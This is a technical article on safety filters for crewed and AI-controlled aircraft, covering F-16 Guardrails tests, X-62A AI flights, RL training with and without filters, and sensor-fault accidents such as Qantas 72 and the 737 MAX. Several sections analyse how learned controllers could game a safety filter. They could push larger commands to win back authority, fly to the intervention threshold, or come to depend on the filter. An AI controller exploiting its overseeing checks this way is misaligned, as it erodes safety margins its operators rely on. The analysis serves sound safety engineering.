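In the next test, the pilot flew straight at the geofence. The filter measured the margin as the time left before the aircraft would reach the fence, so the same distance gave a smaller margin at a higher closing speed. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's. The filter banked and turned the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence.

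The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds. λ was close to 1 during this time. The filter passed on only small roll rates, and the aircraft continued along the fence.

It may seem odd that a recovery maneuver designed to turn the aircraft around could hold it parallel to the fence. The reason is that the pilot's command and the recovery command can cancel each other. Suppose the pilot asks to roll towards the fence at 60 degrees per second and the recovery maneuver asks for 5 degrees per second the other way. The blended roll rate is zero when

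(1 − λ) · 60 = λ · 5

which gives λ = 0.92. If the aircraft drifts closer to the fence, λ rises and the recovery turns it away. If it drifts outward, the pilot's share grows and brings it back. A pilot who asks for 120 degrees per second moves the balance to λ = 0.96, at which the remaining margin is about half as large. A harder push therefore brings the aircraft closer to the limit but not across it, provided the model is accurate.

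### Several limits at once

The team next tested the geofence and the altitude floor together. The pilot climbed to just under 22,000 feet, then flew toward the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down to reach both limits at about the same time. The filter began to intervene about 100 seconds into the test. It rolled the aircraft away from the fence to a bank of about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g. At that bank, 2 g holds altitude, so the commands above 2 g stopped the descent during the turn. The aircraft stayed within both limits until the pilot took over at about 140 seconds and ended the test.

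Two more tests added the load factor limits. In one, the pilot descended from 22,000 feet towards the fence. The filter gradually took control, banked the jet to 75 degrees and brought it parallel to the fence. The pilot tried and failed for about 30 seconds to bank back towards the fence, then turned away and regained control.

Soon afterwards the pilot rolled to 75 degrees in the other direction, lowered the nose and turned hard toward the fence again. The filter intervened a second time, just as the aircraft reached the floor. The pilot pulled hard to get away from the floor, and the filter allowed the pull but limited the commanded load factor to 4 g.

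This moment shows that the filter could combine the three limits without blocking a sensible command. It is weaker evidence that the filter could have kept the aircraft above the floor by itself in such a steep turn, because the pilot was also pulling up.

The other test lasted ten minutes, and the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. At times the filter rolled the aircraft opposite to the pilot's command. The filter took control and gave it back several times, and the aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor. The measured load factor again slightly exceeded its limits during hard pulls.

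### Why the team accepted some oscillation

The team accepted the bouncing near the floor because a stronger recovery would have left the pilot too little authority there. A larger β in the blending rule would reduce early activation by making the recovery's share fall faster with distance from the limit. As a hypothetical example, if the margin is the height above the floor and β is 0.005 per foot, the recovery's share reaches 10 percent about 460 feet above the floor and changes by about 5 percentage points over the last 10 feet. Halving β makes that last change half as steep, which should calm the oscillation, but it raises the 10 percent point to about 920 feet. In a band only 4,000 feet deep, the filter would then alter commands over a large part of the airspace.

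Better recovery maneuvers can help, because they can enlarge the safe set without changing β. For example, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues suggest making the bank angle depend on the distance from the fence, so that the turn begins more gradually. They also cite the optimal interpolation method of van Wijk and colleagues as preliminary work on the oscillation. Tamas Molnar and Aaron Ames worked on both that method and the F-16 paper, and the same Air Force grant helped fund both. Van Wijk and colleagues criticize the original rule for relying on a "subjective" blending function that someone has to tune by hand.

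### Speed, wind and the shape of the fence

In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter could not prevent this because it had no control over the throttle and its model held the speed constant. An aircraft loses a lot of speed in hard turns because the drag from producing lift rises roughly with the square of the load factor. At 3.9 g, this drag is about 15 times as large as in level flight at the same speed.

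Losing speed poses little risk of crossing the geofence, because a slower aircraft turns in a smaller circle at the same bank angle. The greater risk is a stall, since the stalling speed in a 3.9 g turn is nearly twice its normal value. Guardrails could not detect a stall because its model sets the angle of attack to zero. The team proposes adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

Ignoring the wind is less cautious. A wind of 25 meters per second (about 49 knots) towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 215 meters closer during the first 90 degrees of a turn at 200 meters per second and 75 degrees of bank. At 60 degrees of bank, the turn takes longer and the drift is about 460 meters. Designers can allow for this by moving the fence inward, but they need to know how strong the wind may be.

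These tests also used the simplest possible fence, a single straight line. An aircraft that has turned around can fly away from the line forever, so the completed turn can serve as the backup set. Inside a closed area, it would eventually reach the opposite side, so its recovery would have to end in a holding circle that fits inside the area.

### How much the tests prove

The flights are good evidence that blending works in real time on a real fighter, even with a deliberately uncooperative pilot. They are much weaker evidence about how often the filter would fail. Even if the fourteen successful test points had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The pilots also knew about the filter and when to challenge it, so the tests do not show how a surprised pilot would react.

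The proof covers both human and AI operators if their commands meet certain mathematical conditions. But only humans flew in these tests, and an AI controller could behave differently at the limit. It might change its commands faster than a person can, which could reduce or worsen the oscillation. If its developers trained it with the filter running, it could also learn that larger requests recover some of the authority that blending removes.

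Ames and Andrew Singletary, two of the paper's four authors, have a commercial interest in the method. 3Laws Robotics' *3Laws Secures $4.1M in Seed Funding* names Ames as a founder and Singletary as chief executive, and describes control barrier functions as the company's core technology. The Robot Report's *3Laws on robot safety and the evolution of bipedal locomotion* (2024) also identifies Ames as a co-founder. The F-16 paper gives Singletary's position in his biography but does not mention the company in Ames's. The Air Force's involvement makes the basic results more credible, but the developers chose the six tests that the paper describes in detail and made judgments such as calling oscillation "mild".

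In April 2026 the Test Pilot School came closer to supervising an AI with HAVE HOLIDAYS, a test program on the same aircraft, the X-62A. The program put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes the agent as a way to evaluate the updated safety constraints. Neither account mentions Guardrails or reports how well the rules worked.

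## Running an AI controller under a safety filter

Learned controllers flew on the X-62A almost two years before Guardrails did. In December 2022, AFRL and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested AI controllers on the aircraft in 12 flights over 16 days. The controllers from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program flew dogfights, while AFRL's flew engagements beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated, according to AFRL.

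ACE's developers used reinforcement learning. A neural network flies a simulated aircraft, and the training software scores the result with a numerical reward, then adjusts the network to score higher. ACE ran "billions" of these simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

Between December 2022 and September 2023, ACE made 21 test flights and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (DefenseScoop, 2024). In September 2023 the AI flew against a crewed F-16. It started with defensive maneuvers and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That is probably their closing speed, which would put them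 just over a second apart. DARPA has kept the results of the dogfights classified.

NASA had flown neural networks before, but those networks adjusted an existing control system after damage or a jammed control surface. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) dates their first practical use to 2001. The tests raised concerns about the networks' unpredictable behavior in unexpected conditions, and in 2009 NASA began a program to look for simpler methods. The ACE team accepted an unpredictable controller and relied on the X-62A's safety trips to contain it.

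### What the safety trips do

A safety trip is a switching filter in which a person carries out part of the recovery. The system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft, and then hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that things still seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve.

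*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what a safety filter may monitor, including angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load factor, roll rate, and the position and speed of each control surface. Together, the limits are well within what an F-16 can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If a controller raises the load factor by 5 g per second and the filter needs 0.2 seconds to stop the rise, the load factor increases by another 1 g after crossing the limit. The limit therefore has to be at least 1 g below what the aircraft can bear.

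The trips work the same way with any controller, so engineers could switch between AFRL's and DARPA's controllers in minutes. AFRL's team could fly a controller, change it using the flight data and fly it again within hours. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that ACE's engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. Gray said the school rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

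However, each trip ends the maneuver, so the safety pilot has to set up the test again and the engineers don't find out what the AI would have done next. This matters most for a dogfighting controller, because hard turns near the limits help it win. In simulation, ACE's AI consistently beat human pilots, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added such rules before the live flights.

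According to Kohler, the safety pilots never used their disconnect switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI did nothing that alarmed them, but weak evidence about how often it reached a limit, because a trip can disconnect the AI without any action by the pilot. Neither Kohler nor Air & Space Forces Magazine reports how many automatic trips occurred.

### Adding a filter inside the trips

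A filter that adjusts commands before they cause a trip would let a test continue. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues designed such an arrangement for Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. They planned it for the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with three layers of protection:

1. An optimizing filter changes the network's commands to prevent a collision or a geofence violation.
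2. The safety trips disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft nears a limit on its motion.
3. A safety pilot watches for everything else and can take over at any time.

The filter has to keep the aircraft inside the trip limits. If its turn to avoid the leader exceeds one, the trip disconnects the filter mid-turn, and the safety pilot has to finish the maneuver. Hobbs told AFRL that combining several safety systems is one of the biggest challenges in the field.

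Under the plan, the limits also apply during training. Reaching a trip limit ends the training run, so the network earns no further reward. The training also discourages behavior that is undesirable but not immediately dangerous, such as approaching the leader faster than 10 feet per second when the aircraft are 100 to 300 feet apart.

The flights would have first tested the filter with a scripted controller, then compared a network trained without the filter to one trained with it. Guardrails has since flown on the X-62A, but only with human pilots, so that comparison is still missing.

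### Neural networks that steer and avoid traffic

In a project under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace put a run-time monitor around a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centerline using camera images. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional ways of checking this estimate:

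- The preferred monitor calculates the aircraft's position from GPS velocity.
- A second monitor finds the painted line with ordinary image processing. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate.
- The last resort is an inertial monitor, which adds up accelerations from the last good position. A constant error of 0.02 meters per second squared grows to 1 meter after 10 seconds and 9 meters after 30.

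A separate check estimates whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when it can end an intervention.

The monitor can order normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. For example, an aircraft that brakes at 2 meters per second squared needs about 27 meters to stop from 20 knots, but only 7 from 10 knots. If it is heading 5 degrees away from the centerline, it drifts 2.3 meters sideways while stopping from 20 knots and 0.6 meters from 10 knots. Once the aircraft has slowed, the monitor can therefore wait longer before ordering a halt, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

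The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi system, according to the website Assured Autonomy. Cofer reports individual runs but no success rates, so the work shows that the design can catch this kind of error but not how reliably.

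The next project was about avoiding collisions in the air. Boeing had used reinforcement learning to train a network that plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes tests of the network in simulation and on a full-scale airplane. Collins added a monitor and a conventional backup planner. The network and the backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, checks whether each route keeps enough distance from it, and selects one. Checking a whole route gives the monitor more time than checking each control movement, but the result depends on predicting the other aircraft's path correctly.

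*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the engineers also tried the monitor with an intentionally defective network. The properly trained network had a flaw too. Analysis software confirmed that it always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor that checks the separation on the planned route could catch this error even if its cause were unknown.

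### NASA's drone flights

The longest test series used an eight-motor drone with a commercial autopilot instead of a learned controller. NASA treated the autopilot as unassured and added an independent system to monitor it. In 61 flights from August 2021 to July 2022, this system only recorded what it would have done. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports another 54 flights, up to October 2023, in which the system could act on its decisions. The drone flew over an empty test range, and software added virtual buildings and crowds.

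| Hazard | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |
| Pilot's radio link | Lost | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Satellite navigation | Signal quality at failure level | Land immediately |
| Loss of control | Probability combined with expected harm on the ground | None, assigned landing or immediate landing |

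If several hazards occur together, the system prioritizes an immediate landing over an assigned landing, and either over hovering. On one flight, the drone was close to two virtual buildings and above a dense virtual crowd, so the system ordered an immediate landing instead of a hover, as designed. A few more seconds of flight might have brought the drone clear of the crowd, but a fixed order of priority cannot account for that.

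Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost immediately in nearly all cases. The pilot took control after each intervention and flew the drone past the hazard. The system's main weakness is that it relies on the autopilot to carry out the hover and both types of landing, so the monitor can correct a bad route but can't save the drone if the autopilot can no longer fly it. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete design needs an independent controller.

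### Training with the filter on or off

A learned controller adapts to its training conditions, which can include the safety filter, whereas a commercial autopilot behaves the same with or without one.

If a network trains under a filter that caps the load factor at 4 g, commands of 4 g and 6 g produce the same motion and earn the same reward. The reward depends on u_act, the command the filter passes on, and not on u_des, the command the network outputs, so training does not steer the network toward 4 g. This dependence on the filter, as engineers call it, is harmless while the filter works, but if the filter fails or someone turns it off, the aircraft may pull 6 g.

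Training without a filter causes a different problem. If nothing in the reward discourages the network from exceeding 4 g, it learns to do so whenever that increases the reward. Once engineers add the filter, the network keeps issuing commands that the filter changes, and the aircraft no longer responds as it did in training.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects by training 880 controllers. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft got closer. The study trained ten controllers for each combination of task, filter and training method, and tested each one with and without the filter.

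The table shows the results for two-dimensional docking with one learning algorithm and a switching filter that used a precomputed safe set. The last column is the average number of interventions divided by the average number of time steps.

| Training method | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 0.1% |
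| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 69% |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Filter, with its commands recorded as the network's own | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty reduced interventions much more than training with the filter did. Without a penalty, the controllers triggered the filter on most steps, whether or not they had trained with it. Training with the filter mainly improved the docking rate. With this algorithm, recording the filter's commands as the network's own stopped the controllers from learning the task at all. Hamilton and colleagues think this method left the controllers too little opportunity to try alternatives near the limits.

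A controller can depend on the filter even if its docking rate barely changes without it. The controllers trained with the filter but no penalty docked almost as often when it was off, but they broke the speed limits about 155 times per attempt. With a filter that simulated the recovery in flight, turning the filter off cut the docking rate from 92 percent to 34 percent. For controllers trained with a penalty, the rate fell less, from 73 percent to 46 percent. In three dimensions, the controllers trained with a penalty docked about equally often with and without the filter. Controllers trained in the same way also differed in their dependence on the filter, because dependence develops partly by chance.

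Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a filter and penalizing violations. That is practical in simulation, where a crash does no damage. If training has to be safe, for example on a real vehicle, they recommend using the filter and penalizing each intervention. Filters that switched at the last moment produced better controllers than optimizing filters, probably because they left more freedom to explore. These were simple simulated tasks, so the percentages will not apply to aircraft, but a reward that ignores u_des creates the same problem in any vehicle.

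### Newer results on training

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a filter need not prevent a controller from finding the best way to fly, which is a common objection to the practice. The theorem requires a perfect filter, which never lets the system leave the largest safe set and never changes a command that would keep it there. A controller that learns the best behavior under such a filter performs as well as the best possible safe controller, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

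Despite the proof, the controller may still be unsafe without its filter. The proof also does not cover blending filters, which change safe commands as well as unsafe ones, or filters that use anything smaller than the largest safe set. Few aircraft filters could meet the size requirement, because nobody can calculate the largest safe set for a detailed aircraft model. In tests on simulated robots, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered controllers.

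Other experiments support using the filter during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a network learned to steer a drifting car. The filter made large corrections at first, and some early runs still ended in failure. The corrections became smaller as training continued, and the network learned faster than without a filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also reports better performance from fewer training runs.

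*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose how long to wait between commands. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened a simulated drone controller's average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and made the drone's flight less steady. The experiment removed both together, so it cannot show which mattered more, but Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty may account for much of the difference. In the pendulum task, a controller with a fixed waiting time triggered the filter on 80.6 percent of steps even though it had trained with the filter active.

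Engineers can also train the filter itself when the vehicle is too complex for the usual calculations. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter and a controller together, with no safety term in the controller's reward. The controller adapts to the filter's interventions, but the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### How AI controllers differ from pilots

Auto GCAS can avoid interfering because attentive pilots normally pull up before it has to act. A learned controller has no such habit, so if flying lower earns more reward and the filter always prevents a crash, training can teach it to fly right down to the height at which the filter intervenes. Penalizing interventions restores some margin, but the size of the penalty then determines how much.

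A controller that keeps triggering the filter also exposes the filter's faults more often. Suppose a filter fails independently in one of every million interventions on average. A pilot who needs it once in a career will almost certainly never see a failure, but a controller that triggers it ten times a second will reach a million interventions, and on average one failure, in about 28 hours. In the Guardrails tests, pilots pushed against a limit for about half a minute because the test required it. In ordinary flying, a pilot who notices that a command has no effect will usually try something else, but a network that has learned a fixed response will repeat it as long as the situation stays the same.

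A computer can correct its course sooner than a pilot, and it doesn't freeze in surprise or lose consciousness in a hard turn. But it can also reverse its command many times a second. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which controllers that didn't account for the filter kept triggering it, which caused chattering. A filter that keeps control until the danger is past, as Auto GCAS does, avoids chattering but interrupts the controller for longer.

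Pilots also respect many limits that no filter enforces. Guardrails, for example, did not limit airspeed or angle of attack. A pilot who loses speed in a hard turn will normally ease off before the wing stalls, but a network will do so only if stalling lowered its score in training. Designers can easily leave out such a limit, as in ACE's early simulations, where the AI could win with maneuvers that might have broken a real aircraft. If a limit is missing from both the reward and the filter, the network may learn to exceed it whenever doing so raises its score.

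Finally, a pilot can usually feel an intervention or see it on a display. A network whose inputs don't include the filter's output can detect one only from the aircraft's unexpected motion. If the network also uses its own previous command as an input, it may calculate its next command from one that the aircraft never carried out. Designers can avoid this by feeding u_act back to the network and training it with realistic interventions. A warning signal alone would not be enough, because the network also has to learn how to respond to it.

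### AI flights in 2026 and combat drones

AI controllers have since taken on more tasks on the X-62A. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had flown maneuvers to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition. In April, another AI used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept an airborne target. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin disclosed these flights in August.

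It is harder to define what a safety filter must do when the AI relies on live sensor data. In the 2022 flights, the software had the exact positions of the simulated opponents. An AI that intercepts a real aircraft can be wrong about the target's position, and a collision filter that uses the same sensor would have the same error. Kohler describes how the AI used the sensor in the April flights but not how the Air Force kept the two aircraft apart.

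The Air Force is also using the X-62A to prepare for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, combat drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had insisted that fighter pilots must first be convinced the drones are safe to fly with. The accounts of the X-62A flights do not describe the filters planned for these drones. The X-62A's arrangement would not work unchanged on a drone, which has no safety pilot on board to take over after a safety trip. The drone would need an automatic controller that can fly it to safety, or a remote pilot whose radio link still works at that moment.

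## When sensors or flight computers feed the filter bad data

A safety filter never has access to the aircraft's true state x. It works with an estimate x̂, which the computers assemble from sensor readings, so the command that reaches the controls is

u_act = F(x̂, u_des)

If x̂ is wrong, the filter can overrule a pilot who is flying correctly. Small errors are easy to allow for. If the estimate is off by at most ε, and the margin h changes by at most c for each unit of error, then

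h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − c·ε

The designer can therefore use the right-hand side as the filter's margin. If an angle-of-attack sensor can be off by up to 1 degree, this margin reduces the usable range by 1 degree.

This does not work for a broken sensor, which can be wrong by 50 degrees. In the altitude example, the blending filter with β = 0.005 per foot gives the recovery maneuver 5 percent of the command at 600 feet below the ceiling. If a faulty altimeter makes that distance look like 100 feet, the recovery maneuver gets 61 percent, and the pilot loses most of the control even though there is no danger.

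### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without seat belts fastened, and the first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was unrestrained against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the event to a faulty data unit and a flaw in how the computers handled its readings.

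The A330 has three of these units, which supply the computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. For most measurements the computers used the median of the three values, but for angle of attack Airbus had them average sensors 1 and 2. It did this because sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, making the median wrong too.

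A single bad reading can distort an average, so Airbus added checks. If any sensor differed too much from the median for more than 1 second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much, the computers also stopped using new readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value while maneuvering. After the hold, the computers took a new average without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting how far it could jump.

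Unit 1 began sending short false readings, or spikes, two minutes before the first pitch-down. The table follows Airbus's reconstruction of what happened next.

| Time after a spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle of attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 s | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | New spike of 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
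| About 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computers did not reject the unit. An angle of attack of 26 degrees would have put the wing far beyond the stall, so two functions responded. The angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. Another function, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch. The aircraft descended 690 feet before the captain recovered it, and it pitched down again, less sharply, within three minutes.

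The spikes probably arose when the unit attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The ATSB could not find what triggered this. The same unit had behaved this way in September 2006, when the crew received false stall warnings for 30 minutes but the flight path did not change. The computers filtered out almost all the spikes on the 2008 flight as well.

Airbus introduced the flaw while trying to fix a different sensor problem. The A330 and A340 originally used the A320's algorithm. During a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold. Its safety assessment listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but identified only one possible cause, two units failing together.

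### Within the permitted probability

Regulators allow a failure to be more likely if its consequences are less severe. ATSB classified the Qantas pitch-down as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", because it was very unlikely to destroy the aircraft. Near the ground, the computers would have commanded a much weaker pitch-down or none. European guidance allowed a hazardous failure up to 100 times per billion flight hours. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with this one event, a rate of

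1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or 36 per billion hours. The flaw therefore met the permitted probability for its class, as ATSB found.

One event is too few to measure a rate well. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 200 per billion hours, and the upper end is twice the permitted maximum. The observed rate was also 36 times the limit of Airbus's own stricter target, which was less than 1 per billion hours. Airbus had calculated a rate below that target because it considered only the simultaneous failure of two units.

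### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX's two accidents, automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high. Its purpose was to make the MAX behave like earlier 737s near the stall, according to Code7700's *case study lion air 610*. MCAS was not a fly-by-wire envelope limiter. The MAX has conventional pitch controls, and MCAS did not check or cap the pilot's commands.

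The accidents still matter for safety filters because MCAS was vulnerable in the same way as the A330's protection. In both systems, when a sensor reading crossed a threshold, software moved a control surface against the pilot's wishes. The stabilizer also stays where the motor leaves it, whereas the A330's pilots regained control of the elevators once the false reading had faded.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor. Maintenance staff had not noticed the fault, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side of the nose, but MCAS used only the faulty one. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilots used the trim switches on their control wheels to tilt the stabilizer back. This reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds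 later because the reading was still high.

Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, but nothing limited the total. If a crew reversed only 1.5 degrees of each full activation, the stabilizer would end up 1 degree further nose-down every time. The Lion Air crew tried to counter the system until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

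Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found that the Lion Air crew lost control because the faulty sensor was the only one supplying MCAS, a system Boeing had not disclosed to pilots, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). The aircraft had had similar problems on its previous flight. Five months after that crash, a similar malfunction brought down another MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Regulators then grounded the fleet.

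Boeing had classified a false MCAS activation as "major", a level below "hazardous". KNKT found that this rating depended on assumptions about pilots' responses that proved wrong once MCAS acted repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within three seconds and had not examined repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Under US guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

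A single sensor that stayed wrong was enough to trigger MCAS, and that fault is much more common than the two spikes with a particular spacing needed to trigger the A330's flaw.

### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the crew while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB account republished in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025) on the independent website NTSB Reports. The autopilot corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another, according to preliminary US data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*.

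JetBlue's maintenance staff identified the second of the aircraft's two ELACs as faulty and replaced it. Airbus then found a weakness in ELAC B L104, one combination of ELAC hardware and software. On 28 November it told airlines to replace the software, and European and US regulators made the change mandatory before an aircraft's next flight with passengers. The recall covered about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The US emergency order covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Airlines could load the replacement software directly into many of the computers, but about 1,000 older aircraft needed new hardware, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Kammel and Philip's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

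Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation", which can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. But *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, the solar research center at the Royal Observatory of Belgium, says that no burst of solar protons was under way that day and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. Airbus reached its conclusion by testing possible causes on a simulator and ruling out all the others. This evidence is indirect, but direct evidence would be hard to find because a flipped bit leaves no damage.

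The cause has not been officially determined. The NTSB's preliminary report, issued in January 2026, described the investigation as ongoing, and the agency has not published a final report. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued on 8 July, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to install approved newer versions as well as L103+, the older version they had to go back to in 2025. According to EASA, the worst case is an elevator movement that overloads the structure.

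Neither EASA nor the NTSB attributes the pitch-down to an envelope protection. The case is relevant because the ELACs also help enforce the A320's flight envelope, and a computer that corrupts its own data can move the elevators wrongly even if every sensor reading is correct.

### Voting among sensors

Using the median of three readings, as the 777 does with its radio altimeters, protects against any single faulty sensor. In the Qantas case, the median angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees throughout. If the flight computers had compared the new value with that median when the 1.2-second hold ended, they would have prevented the pitch-down.

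Voting depends on sensors failing independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that at least two of the three fail in the same hour is about

3 · (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is less than one in a billion. But ice can block two sensors at once, as it did on the Lufthansa A321 in 2014, and the two that agree then outvote the one that is right.

The 737 MAX has only two angle-of-attack sensors, so MCAS could not have outvoted a faulty one and would have had to switch itself off when they disagreed. That would have prevented both accidents with little loss of protection, because MCAS is useful only at unusually high angles of attack. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors. Sensor voting would probably not have helped the JetBlue flight if, as Airbus believes, the data was corrupted inside a computer.

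Designers also have to choose how long the voting software tolerates a disagreement. The A330's 1-second rule allowed for brief disturbances, but a sensor could produce any number of shorter spikes without being rejected. Airbus has since removed the hold and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its output oscillates repeatedly. A very strict check would reject healthy sensors in turbulence, and the aircraft could lose some of its protections.

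### Checking readings against physics

Computers can also compare a reading with the aircraft's motion. With the wings level and the air still,

α = θ − γ

where α is the angle of attack, θ the pitch angle and γ the angle of the flight path above the horizontal. The Qantas aircraft was in level flight, so its pitch angle was also about 2.3 degrees. For an angle of attack of 26 degrees to be real at that pitch, the aircraft would have had to be descending at nearly 24 degrees. At an assumed 240 meters per second, it would have been losing about 19,000 feet per minute, while the altimeters showed a steady height.

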